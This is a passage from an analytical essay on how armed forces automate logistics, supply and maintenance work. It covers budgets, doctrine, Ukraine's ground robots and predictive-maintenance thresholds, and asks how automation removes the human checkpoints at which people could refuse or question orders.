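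A total for autonomous logistics is harder to find. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department requested $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", but that figure includes drones of every kind. Contested logistics means supplying forces while an enemy attacks the supply lines. Budget lines that buy only supply equipment can be much smaller. For fiscal year 2025, the Marine Corps requested $16.3 million for a programme of resupply drones, according to HigherGov's *Unmanned Expeditionary Systems*. The Senate's 2027 spending bill contains $390 million for three used ships to carry troops and cargo.

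### China, Britain and NATO

China's government publishes much less. It announced a 2025 defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan but gave no separate figure for AI or logistics. Its white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) describes "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for more unmanned and intelligent combat forces.

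For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University searched Chinese military purchasing notices from eight months of 2020 and found 343 contracts related to AI. About a tenth were for logistics and predictive maintenance, which means repairing or replacing a part when data suggest it will soon fail. The sample is old and leaves out secret purchases, but it shows that the Chinese military was buying AI for support work before today's AI agents existed.

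Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) recommended automating at least 20% of the defence ministry's personnel, finance and commercial functions by July 2028, cutting the cost of civilian staff by at least 10% by 2030, and moving military personnel from back offices to front-line roles. The government accepted all the review's recommendations. NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters in March 2025 and said the purchase had taken only six months from the statement of need.

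### Why armed forces automate support work

A shortage of recruits is a stronger motive for automation in some countries than in others. The US Army fell about 15,000 short of its recruiting goal in fiscal year 2022 and missed its goal again the next year. By 2025 the US services were meeting their goals, yet the push for AI has intensified since then, so recruiting cannot be the main American reason. Japan still has a shortage. Its Self-Defense Forces recruited only about half the people they wanted in fiscal year 2023, and the defence ministry's 2024 AI policy refers to the country's shrinking population. A program that does a job no one applied for doesn't replace a person who might have refused an order, but it makes it less likely that such a person will ever hold that job.

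Attacks on supply lines are a stronger reason to automate. A 2009 US Army study estimated that one person was killed or wounded for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan. In Ukraine, cheap drones now attack trucks many kilometres behind the front. Using driverless trucks on such roads removes people who could have refused to drive, but it also spares them the risk of being killed, and many drivers would accept that trade.

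The savings from automation are less clear. The Senate's 2027 bill provides $202.9 billion, nearly a fifth of its total, for the pay and benefits of service members and their families. If the Pentagon spent up to Maven's ceiling evenly over five years, the system would cost about $2,600 a year for each of 100,000 users, far less than a soldier's pay. That figure excludes computing and training, and Maven saves on pay only if the Pentagon then employs fewer people.

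In the short run, command software may compete with support work for money. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) points out that the military mostly pays for this software from the same operating accounts as training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran has drained those accounts. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells such software and wants Congress to fund it separately, but the competition for operating money is real regardless.

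American officials talk most about speed and endurance. Stanley said of the analysts who used to watch surveillance video that "they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things". He also told the September conference that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last, and that he wanted to connect supply data back to the factories to prepare for fights of 90 to 180 days. Automation can help with both. How much it helps to remove a person's approval depends on the job. Waiting an hour for a sergeant to approve an order for brake pads adds only 0.2% to a three-week delivery time, but an hour is too long to wait for permission to fire at an incoming missile.

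### Prediction and judgment

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They treat AI as a cheap way to make predictions, and they count filling in missing information as prediction, along with forecasting. A decision also needs judgment, which they define as deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. When something becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever is used with it, so cheap prediction makes good data and sound judgment more valuable.

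A supply decision shows the difference. Suppose a program estimates that a unit will run out of brake pads with probability p. Sending pads that the unit does not need costs w, and leaving it short costs s. Sending them is worthwhile if p × s is greater than (1 − p) × w, which is the same as

p > w / (w + s)

If a wasted delivery costs $1,000 and a truck stuck without brakes costs $9,000, the program should send the pads whenever p is above 10%. Years of repair records can supply p, and few people will argue about w and s. But if the load is ammunition and the road is under fire, w includes the drivers' lives and s includes the lives of the soldiers waiting for the shells. Records may still help to estimate p, but someone has to decide how much risk to the drivers is acceptable.

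Goldfarb and Lindsay derive four cases from this. Where data are good and goals are clear, machines can decide. Where data are good but people disagree about goals, machines can predict and people should choose. Where both are poor, people have to do the whole job. The dangerous case is clear goals with poor data, because the task looks suitable for a machine but the machine will get it wrong. They expect automation to work best in administration and logistics, where conditions are most like those in a civilian business.

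That description fits a peacetime warehouse well, but war can quickly move the same warehouse into the dangerous case. Units may use a year's worth of parts in a week, and the enemy may destroy a depot or feed false data into the system. A forecast trained on peacetime orders will then be wrong, even though the goals are as clear as ever. The armed force would need experienced supply staff just after it had got used to working without them.

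The argument is less reassuring about checkpoints, because judgment can matter more while fewer people exercise it. If headquarters sets w and s once for all of an army's brake pad orders, it makes a judgment that used to be divided among thousands of supply sergeants. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, see the rapid spread of AI through the US department as a reconfiguration of decision-making authority, and these settings are a small example of it. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is also about judgment that serves an organisation's aims. Someone who refuses an order because the aim itself is wrong is exercising judgment too, but of a kind that few commanders would want.

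### Are support posts disappearing?

Militaries have cut some support posts, but mostly for reasons other than AI. According to its 2019 white paper, China cut its armed forces by 300,000 and the staff of non-combat units by almost half. That reorganisation came before modern language models. In February 2025 the US Defense Department announced that it would cut its civilian workforce of roughly 900,000 by 5 to 8%. It relied mainly on resignations, early retirement and a hiring freeze, and did not launch GenAI.mil until that December. Although AI did not cause these cuts, it may make them permanent if the remaining staff hand the extra work to software.

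Britain's plan would move some uniformed office staff into front-line units, where they could still refuse orders, but not the same orders as in their office jobs. Automation also creates new roles. The US Army announced a career field for AI officers in December 2025, and the Marine Corps has told its commands to appoint someone to lead the introduction of Maven. People in these roles may be better placed to notice a faulty system than the clerks whose work the system takes over, but there are likely to be fewer of them.

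In other cases a force abolishes posts that were already empty. In 2024 the US Army announced that it would cut about 24,000 posts, and stressed that most were unfilled. Cutting an empty post does not immediately change who could refuse an order, but it means the post can't be filled later.

The most striking evidence that far fewer people could do the same work comes from targeting. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an Army corps using Maven needed only about 20 people in exercises to nearly match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. This suggests that a workforce could shrink by the factor of 100 used in the earlier model, though exercises are easier than war and the comparison does not mean that the Army dismissed 1,980 people.

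Authorised US troop numbers are rising for now. Congress authorised 1,276,700 active-duty troops for fiscal year 2025 and 1,302,800 for 2026, and the Army's 2027 request plans for growth in personnel alongside modernization, according to Greenberg Traurig. These totals don't separate support troops from fighters, and they can't show whether checkpoints are being lost, since a supply sergeant can keep the same post after the software stops waiting for an answer. The best measure of checkpoints would be the number of steps that still wait for a person, but no armed force appears to publish it.

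### Rules that cover only weapons

The best-known American rule on military autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many of the more autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive excludes unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a driverless truck full of artillery shells or the program that sends the truck.

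The directive is also department policy, not a statute. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, which on a plain reading could include parts of the directive.

Congress may give it a firmer basis. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar language into its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027 in June 2026. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, but these requirements mostly concern the use of force. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize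 uses" of the technology.

None of this was law by mid-October. The House had passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Stassis, 2026, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*), but the Senate version had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, set up a committee to study the military implications of advanced AI but did not make the directive's standard law.

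The UN talks in Geneva are similarly narrow in scope. Governments asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, with a 2026 deadline. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Its working text concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, so even a strong treaty based on it would not cover supply, maintenance or personnel systems.

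### Rules that reach support work

Broader rules are less demanding. The US Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles for AI cover both combat and non-combat functions. Personnel are to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for what AI does. It is uncertain how far these principles still apply, because in his strategy Hegseth ordered the AI office to align all existing AI policy with his directions.

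The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It covers support work in more detail. The US description of military AI includes payroll, accounting, recruiting and promotion. The declaration says endorsing governments should train users to resist automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice even when the user could have known it was wrong. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

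NATO's principles of responsible use also cover AI in general and include the ability to disengage a system. Britain has gone further by turning its principles into internal rules. The defence ministry's Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) applies to AI across the ministry and requires each major part of the ministry to have a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. A worried clerk can complain to that officer but does not gain the right to stop anything.

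Under the US military's *Joint Publication 4-0*, the official task of logisticians is to estimate whether a commander's plan can be supplied and to point out where it will fall short. The doctrine provides no separate step for deciding whether the plan is right. The commander of a regional or functional command can order subordinate forces to share or redirect supplies.

A logistics estimate can still stop an operation. A logistician who reports that there is only enough fuel for three days may have more influence than one who objects on principle, and does not have to disobey anyone. Estimates also leave room for quiet resistance, as when railway workers at Luga claimed a shortage of locomotives in 1917. A system that tracks every locomotive would make that excuse much harder to use. It would also reveal real shortages sooner, which matters because commanders have lost many more operations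 to bad estimates than to sabotage by their own clerks.

### What "human judgment" obliges anyone to do

Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Senate committee proposed its additions partly because "appropriate" had no clear definition. The United States defended this flexibility in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that what is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where and when to switch on a defensive system that then fires by itself. This makes sense for a ship under missile attack, because a missile could sink it while the crew waited for approval of each shot.

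The same flexibility makes the phrase a weak protection for checkpoints. The directive places the duty on commanders and operators, so it does not cover the loader, the mechanic or the supply clerk. It also sets no minimum time for a decision, so an officer who has twenty seconds to look at a recommendation may satisfy the rule if the department considers that appropriate for the system.

The Senate draft would help a person who wanted to intervene by requiring usable controls and enough information, but it would still be up to that person to use them. Testing would matter a great deal, because an operator cannot sensibly overrule a system whose weaknesses no one has measured. The draft assigns testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

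The draft is much stricter on nuclear weapons. It would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, but would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. In 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping had already agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A reported understanding between Trump and Xi in November 2026 has a much wider scope. After the two met in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Taken literally, that could include a decision to send fuel or ground an aircraft. But Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. No one has explained what "involved" would require, so a sergeant who approves 400 supply orders with one click could count as involved in all of them.

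## Supply and transport

In pull logistics, a unit requests supplies, and people further back check, approve and deliver them. Each of those 400 orders would have started with such a request. In push logistics, a headquarters sends supplies based on a forecast, without a request. Push logistics is older than computers, since any quartermaster can work out how much a thousand soldiers will eat. Sensors and forecasting software now let armed forces push goods with less predictable demand, such as shells. An armed force can automate either system, but automating push logistics removes more checkpoints because nobody has to request the supplies.

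### A request for shells under pull logistics

Suppose an artillery battery has 260 shells left and wants 200 more. The battery's supply sergeant counts the shells and sends a request. This first checkpoint is within the unit that will fire the shells, and no shells move unless the sergeant asks for them. A clerk at a higher headquarters then checks whether the battery may have this type of shell and whether the number makes sense. The clerk can send back a request for 2,000 that should have been for 200, or put off handling an unwelcome one. Next, an officer compares the request with those of other units and approves, reduces or rejects it. Of the three, the officer has the clearest authority to refuse and probably knows the most about what the shells are for.

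At the depot, an ammunition handler finds the shells, checks their markings and condition, and issues them in exchange for a signature. The handler can hold back damaged shells or an order with faulty paperwork. A driver who can see the load, the road and the destination then takes the shells to the battery. The driver might refuse because the road is under fire or, like the dockworkers in Genoa, because of the cargo. When the truck arrives, a soldier counts the shells and signs for them. By then six people have had a chance to stop or delay the delivery.

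All six can also do harm. A clerk can lose an urgent request. A sergeant who expects the officer to cut requests may ask for 300 shells to get 200, which leaves another unit short. Some people steal. In 2021 the Associated Press counted at least 1,900 US military firearms lost or stolen during the 2010s, some of them from armories and supply warehouses.

### The same shells under push logistics

In an automated push system, sensors on the ammunition racks, or the battery's firing log, report how many shells are left. A model forecasts how many the battery will fire, and a program calculates how many to send:

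n = d × L + b − s

Here d is the forecast daily use, L is the delivery time in days, b is a reserve against surprises and s is the stock on hand. If a battery fires 120 shells a day, a delivery takes three days, the reserve is 100 and the battery has 260 shells, it needs 120 × 3 + 100 − 260 = 200 more. An optimiser, a program that searches for the plan with the highest score, shares out the depot's stock and picks the routes. A warehouse system releases the shells and a driverless vehicle delivers them.

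The battery gets the same 200 shells, but the sergeant does not have to ask for them. If the battery is about to move, or the sergeant has doubts about its targets, the sergeant now has to stop a delivery already on its way. The software replaces the clerk's check with a rule and the officer's approval with a setting. The rule will catch an extra zero more reliably than a tired clerk but will miss mistakes its designers did not expect. A soldier at the battery still unloads the vehicle, but sending the shells back would mostly hurt the soldier's own unit.

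### Who gets the shells

The officer had the hardest decision, because a depot often does not have enough for everyone. Suppose it has 300 shells. Battery A, which holds a bridge, needs 200. Battery B, which is preparing an attack, also needs 200, and Battery C, which guards a supply road, needs 100. An optimiser could choose the deliveries x that maximise

w_A × x_A + w_B × x_B + w_C × x_C

as long as they total no more than 300 and no battery gets more than it needs. Each w is a priority weight, the value that someone has put on a shell delivered to that battery. Under this rule the program fills the need with the highest weight, then the one with the next highest, until the shells run out.

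| Rule | A (needs 200) | B (needs 200) | C (needs 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 3, 2 and 1 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Weights of 3, 3.1 and 1 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Weights of 3, 2 and 1, but everyone gets at least 20% of what they need | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| No weights, everyone gets the same share of what they need | 120 | 120 | 60 |

Raising B's weight from 2 to 3.1, just above A's, moves 100 shells from the bridge to the attack. Raising it to 30 would have the same effect. C gets nothing in either case, although nobody considered its need and decided to refuse it. A human officer might have sent C a few shells anyway, out of caution or because C's sergeant had phoned twice. A designer can write that caution into the software as a minimum share, but has to think of it beforehand.

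The planner also has to account for the danger of each route. Suppose the road to A is under fire, so the planner subtracts 1.5 from the value of each shell sent there, and 0.2 for the safer roads to B and C. With the original weights, A now scores 1.5 and B scores 1.8, so B gets its full 200 shells and A gets 100. If driverless trucks then replace the drivers, the planner might cut A's penalty to 0.5, which raises its score to 2.5 and gives it the full 200. Removing the drivers therefore shifts supplies towards units in the most dangerous places. This could save the soldiers at the bridge, or let a commander keep them there longer than is wise.

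Commanders have always had the authority to set priorities, but many clerks, officers, handlers and drivers each had a small say in how closely deliveries followed them. An optimiser follows the priorities exactly, so whoever sets its weights takes over all of those small decisions. That may be a staff officer rather than the commander, or a contractor whose default values nobody has looked at since they were chosen. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* proposes that AI optimise "supply prioritization" itself when ports are unavailable. But a program can only work out priorities from some larger goal, such as holding one island before another, and a person still has to choose that goal.

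This gives a bad commander more power, since he or she could leave a unit without fuel by changing one number. The depot staff would see only a schedule with no delivery for that unit. But weights can be easier to check than people. If the system records every change, an inspector can find out who raised B's weight and when, whereas clerks seldom write down their favours.

### The Defense Logistics Agency's bots

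The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies for all the US services, already automates much of its routine ordering. It handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, according to Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). Adarryl Roberts, the agency's chief information officer, said the next step was to keep orders automated without having to "kick out for a human" to fix them. A person looks at one of these orders only when the software cannot process it, so these failures create an accidental checkpoint. Most of the fixes probably concern prices and part numbers, so automating them would speed up ordering and prevent few serious objections.

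The Defense Logistics Agency had nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" running autonomously in September 2026, according to *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026). The agency has also described nearly 200 automations as robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps, such as copying data from one system to another. The similar number suggests these are the same bots. If so, most of them follow a script and make few decisions, and "agentic" may overstate what they do.

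One team's bots route referrals, notify suppliers and retrieve proof of delivery. Skelton reports in *Bot boost* (2026) that they completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours, or about 14 minutes per record. A clerk could notice something odd in that time, though one who handles dozens of records a day may give few of them much thought. The agency estimates that its automations save 300,000 hours a year, or about 1,500 hours per automation, which is a little less than one full-time job.

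Roberts said in February 2026 that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy, and that AI should be "a decision enabler, not a decision maker" (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). But he told the audience not to wait for perfect data, because the agency already makes decisions with imperfect data. His description of AI as an enabler is hard to reconcile with the aim of orders that no person touches, since placing an order is a decision, if usually a small one.

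The agency says it does not mean to replace its staff. It opened a transformation centre in July 2026. In *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (Goulait, 2026), the centre's deputy director, Sean De Lorenzo, says a quick win would be to cut steps from complex processes. Cutting steps could remove human checkpoints even if the agency kept every employee. The centre also wants to show all stock on one screen, down to the individual bin, which would help employees spot shortages or theft.

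### Planning software for the Pacific

A Marine planner who wants to know whether a unit has what it needs must query several databases and build a spreadsheet, which can take days. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific is testing whether Manifest, a "logistics decision engine" made by Tagup, can do this in hours or less, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). Manifest combines maintenance and stock records with data on more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts. It is supposed to produce several courses of action and estimate how each would affect readiness, cost and risk.

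A person still chooses, so this is decision support. But the planner who built the spreadsheet by hand had to look at the records and may have noticed one that made no sense. A planner who receives three finished options sees less of the data and may never learn of a fourth that the software ranked too low to show. The Marines are still at an early stage, with a contract worth $2.1 million. Tagup says Manifest cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25% and the amount of material handled by 30% without harming readiness. These are the seller's figures, and peacetime readiness does not show whether a smaller stock would be enough in a war.

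In September 2026, General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, called systems that deliver just in time, with small stocks and as little waste as possible, a "self-induced vulnerability" because an enemy can study and disrupt them (Lawrence, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, 2026). Reed wants "randomized push logistics", in which AI forecasts demand and varies the routes. This would also make supply movements harder for a rival to interpret.

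Random routes may also make orders harder for the command's own people to question. A driver who takes the same road every Tuesday will notice an unusual trip, but a driver whose route always changes has no usual trip to compare it with. A unit that receives less than it expected also cannot easily tell whether the cause was chance, an error or somebody's choice. If the software recorded each random draw and the reasons for the delivery, an inspector could still find out. Reed was describing an aim, and he said that the command was still building the data layer and faced scarce data and flawed synthetic data.

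### The Army's robot boats

The US Army has so few working boats in the Pacific that it may have to choose between a robot boat and no boat. It had about 70 vessels there in 2024, down from 134 in 2018, and fewer than 40% of them (under 28) were fit for use, according to Army Times' *Army wants up to 100 drone boats to fill watercraft gap* (2026). Major General Gavin Gardner, who commands the Army's logistics headquarters in Hawaii, wants a test vessel as early as summer 2027 and then a fleet of 30 to 100. Drone vessels are one of five ways the command is trying to fill the gap, and the US military already uses the smallest ones, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Defence Blog's *Pentagon wants dozens of robot cargo boats* describes a request for larger ones that can carry two shipping containers on a round trip of 1,600 nautical miles.

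Army trials show that people would remain to plan missions and to supervise or control the boats. In one trial, soldiers planned several missions beforehand and the boats carried them out alone, but a person could step in. The U.S. Army's *Redefining logistics* calls this a "human-on-the-loop" configuration. Becky Brashears, an Army concepts developer, was impressed by "how one Soldier can control many" boats, according to MilitarySpot's *Army using autonomous ship to shore resupply*. In a separate exercise, someone on the U.S. East Coast controlled a vessel near Hawaii, Gardner told Warrior Maven in *Army Pacific develops AI enabled watercraft robots for land sea targeting attack*.

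A crew at sea can look into a container and turn back, while an operator thousands of miles away may know only its number. But if one soldier controls ten boats, that soldier's refusal holds up ten cargoes, though only until the Army finds one willing replacement. Dockworkers and soldiers would presumably still load and unload the boats, so automation would remove witnesses from the voyage before it removed them from the ports.

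### Ukraine's ground robots

Far more wartime evidence comes from Ukraine. Small Russian drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles to make supply runs, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). Nearly every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion of ground robots, which bring up ammunition, food and water and carry back the wounded.

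These robots completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions from January to November 2026, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly count rose from 7,511 in January to 14,059 in May, 31,398 in October and 31,769 in November. Growth almost stopped in November, but one month is too little to tell whether the robots have taken over most of the runs they can manage. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) gives their load as 200 to 300 kg per mission. If every mission in November had been a full supply run, the robots would have carried about 210 to 320 tonnes a day for the whole front.

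The share of front-line supplies that robots carry is less certain. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts it at roughly 80%. PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* gives up to 90%, but only for some of the most robotized formations, so 80% looks high as an average. Both figures cover only the last few kilometres, since trucks can still bring supplies most of the way. Ukraine's government wants robots to do all front-line logistics, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026).

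Ukraine also uses a formula to help decide which units get equipment. Units log each mission in Delta, the army's battle management software, and specialists from Brave1, a defence technology body, verify the result. The unit then earns points to spend on equipment in an online market. By mid-2026, troops had used these points to order almost 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of ground robots. Units choose what they buy, as in pull logistics, but whoever sets the points for each kind of mission decides which units can buy more. A unit with many robots can also use them to earn points for more. Because units are rewarded for the missions they report, the accuracy of the mission counts depends heavily on Brave1's checks.

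Both armies lose many robots. One Ukrainian evacuation took four (Murdoch, *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, 2026). Ukraine claims more than 4,000 hits on Russian ground robots in 2026, and says that Russia has had to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs again as a result. But the General Staff's own tally is only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, 2026). The two counts may define a hit differently, but both need caution because the higher one covers the shorter period. If the claim about supply runs is right, an army that automates its transport may suddenly need drivers again.

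People still operate these robots remotely, so the robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). Someone has to steer, load, charge and repair each robot. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that one armed robot held a position for 45 days with no soldier beside it, but people serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours. A photograph from November 2026 shows soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sandy ground. Although no average has been published for the number of people supporting each robot, most of the work remains and has moved away from the road.

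Ukraine's experience shows that robots can take drivers out of danger on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when software chooses the cargo and the destination, because the operator, the loader and the receiving soldiers can all still refuse.

### Bad data, false data and jamming

A push system gives no warning when its stock data are wrong. If 100 of the battery's 260 shells are useless but the sensors count them, the system sends 200 shells when the battery needs 300. Under pull logistics the sergeant would have asked for 300, and the request would also have corrected the records. Sensors may well make fewer mistakes than hurried soldiers, but relying on sensors alone is dangerous because there is no second source to reveal their errors. Letting any unit correct its own figure by message keeps most of the benefit of the sergeant's request and adds little work.

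An enemy can cause the same failure on purpose. Reed warned that enemies could manipulate algorithms to lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". If someone changed the battery's reported stock from 260 to 460, its calculated need would fall to zero and the depot would send it nothing. A clerk who knew that the battery had been firing all week might find this odd and phone to check. Software could also catch the change by comparing the stock report with the firing log, unless the attacker had changed both.

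Jamming affects vehicles as well as data, because remotely operated robots need a control link. The larger boats that the Army wants will depend on a secure and continuous flow of data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army G-4 Charts the Course for Autonomous Watercraft*. Designers have to choose what a vehicle does when it loses contact. If it stops, the enemy can strand a whole convoy by jamming it. If it goes on alone, the supplies may arrive, but nobody can call it back if the order turns out to be a mistake.

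Jamming is also an argument for push logistics, in which a depot sends supplies based on a forecast instead of waiting for requests. A unit whose radios are jammed cannot request ammunition and may run out before the depot sends more. With a forecast, the depot can keep supplying the unit, but it risks sending supplies to a position that the enemy has already taken.

### Drivers, clerks and what they can refuse

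Ukraine's robots replace drivers on roads where they might well be killed, but people at both ends still decide what the robots carry. The Defense Logistics Agency's bots take over steps at which a clerk might have noticed a problem, without protecting anyone from danger. Armed forces can therefore protect drivers without giving up every human checkpoint, by sending robots down the most dangerous roads while still requiring one person to request the shells and another to release them.

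The gains in transport are large but hard to count. Ukraine's ministry reports the number of missions and says only that each one "can potentially help protect" lives. Even if only one robot mission in a thousand replaced a trip that would have killed someone, robots would have saved about 200 lives in eleven months. The savings from less theft and waste are more speculative. They come mostly from better records, which an army can keep without removing anyone's power to stop an order.

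Replacing drivers with robots prevents different kinds of refusal depending on who the drivers are and where they work. Ukrainian drivers have little reason to object to taking shells to soldiers who are defending the country, so the refusals that robots prevent there are probably mostly refusals to risk death. But the same robots could also deliver ammunition for use against protesters at home, a job to which a human driver would have strong reason to object.

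## Maintenance and the release of equipment for use

A truck or aircraft loaded with ammunition still cannot leave until someone declares it fit to use. In the US Air Force, a mechanic who finds a dangerous fault enters a red X in the aircraft's records. The aircraft stays on the ground until someone with special authority checks the repair and clears the mark. A senior maintenance officer can sometimes approve a single flight to a place that can fix it. Before the pilot takes the aircraft, a senior maintainer reviews the records and signs a release. Army mechanics use a similar X for vehicles, and a commander may circle it to allow limited use, such as one trip at low speed.

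Mechanics can formally refuse to release equipment for use, a power few other support workers have. A supply clerk, for example, is expected not to hold up a valid request. A mechanic who will not sign for a cracked part is doing the job properly, and anyone who wants to use the machine anyway needs the authority to overrule the mechanic and usually has to sign for that decision. Armed forces accept the delay because a mistake can kill the crew.

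A mechanic's power to ground an aircraft covers only the condition of the machine. A mechanic may not ground a sound aircraft because its target is a school, but can hide such an objection behind a technical fault, as some aircrews did in Algiers in 1961. Complex aircraft nearly always have something wrong with them, so a superior would struggle to prove the excuse false. Commanders can also abuse the system by pressing a tired mechanic to sign for an aircraft that should stay on the ground. Sensors make both kinds of dishonesty harder because they record the aircraft's condition independently of the mechanic and the commander.

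### From sensor reading to work order

Traditionally, mechanics replace a part after a fixed number of hours or when it breaks. Predictive maintenance uses data on the part's condition to estimate when it will fail. Suppose a helicopter gearbox has a vibration sensor. After each flight, a program compares the sensor's readings with those from gearboxes that later failed, and it now estimates that this gearbox has 40 flying hours left. The army has set the alert threshold at 50 hours, so the program issues an alert and opens a work order, which reserves a mechanic and a new gearbox.

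The next step determines whether a human checkpoint remains. A mechanic might inspect the gearbox and close the order if it is sound. Alternatively, the software might take the helicopter off the flying schedule by itself and schedule every helicopter without an alert before anyone has looked at it, in which case the absence of an alert would have replaced the signature.

Predictions of part failure are never exact. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 helicopters, each with one gearbox of the same type, and 20 of the gearboxes are about to fail. A program that catches 90% of the failing gearboxes and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will issue 18 true alerts and 0.05 × 980 = 49 false ones. It classifies about 95% of the gearboxes correctly, but only 27% of its alerts are true, because sound gearboxes far outnumber failing ones. A mechanic who checks all 67 alerts will find nothing wrong almost three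 times out of four, and may start closing them without looking. The program also misses two failing gearboxes, so someone still has to do routine inspections to find them.

Moving the threshold changes the balance between these errors. In the table, the program wrongly flags 15% of sound gearboxes at 100 hours and about 1% at 25 hours.

| Alert when estimated life is below | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alerts | Helicopters grounded |
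|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 19 | 1 | 147 | 166 |
| 50 hours | 18 | 2 | 49 | 67 |
| 25 hours | 14 | 6 | 10 | 24 |

Going from 50 hours to 100 catches one more failure and adds 98 false alerts. This is worthwhile if a failure does more harm than 98 needless groundings. In peacetime, that is probably true of a gearbox whose failure would kill the crew, but not of a cabin heater. In war, it may not be true even of the gearbox, because a helicopter grounded needlessly cannot pick up the wounded.

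A commander who wants more sorties (flights by single aircraft) could instead cut the threshold to 25 hours. That would release 43 helicopters at once, 39 of them sound and four with a gearbox about to fail. Under the old system, the commander would have had to persuade or overrule mechanics one aircraft at a time. Now the commander changes one number, and the mechanics may notice only that they get fewer alerts. Someone who wanted to stop an operation could also raise the threshold to 100 hours and ground 99 more helicopters. Mechanics could object in either case if they were shown the estimated life of every gearbox and any change to the threshold.

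### Twenty years of slow adoption

The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the services were testing the method on some weapons but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) puts spending on weapons maintenance at nearly $90 billion a year. A GAO director told 13News Now that in many cases the services were waiting for things to break before replacing them.

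Units that waited for a part to break before ordering a new one could not act on a forecast, and the services were only starting to let them order ahead. Defense News (2022) also noted GAO's finding of little support for predictive maintenance among rank-and-file maintainers. Army and Navy officials told GAO that it might have prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 fighters, but their experience with it was limited, and the services generally had no measures to show whether it worked.

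GAO made 16 recommendations, and seven were still open in January 2026. Only the Navy had carried out all the recommendations made to it. Six of the seven concern measuring or monitoring results in the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps. A service that does not know how often its alerts are right cannot sensibly set the threshold for issuing them, and its mechanics have little reason to trust an alert over their own inspection. The slow adoption has left the mechanics' judgment in place, but it may also have led to deaths in accidents that a forecast would have prevented.

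### The F-35 and its missing records

The F-35, an American stealth fighter that many allies also fly, is a well-documented case of software grounding aircraft. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, built the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), a set of more than 65 applications for maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and other work. Problems with its record-keeping, more than bad forecasts, kept many jets on the ground.

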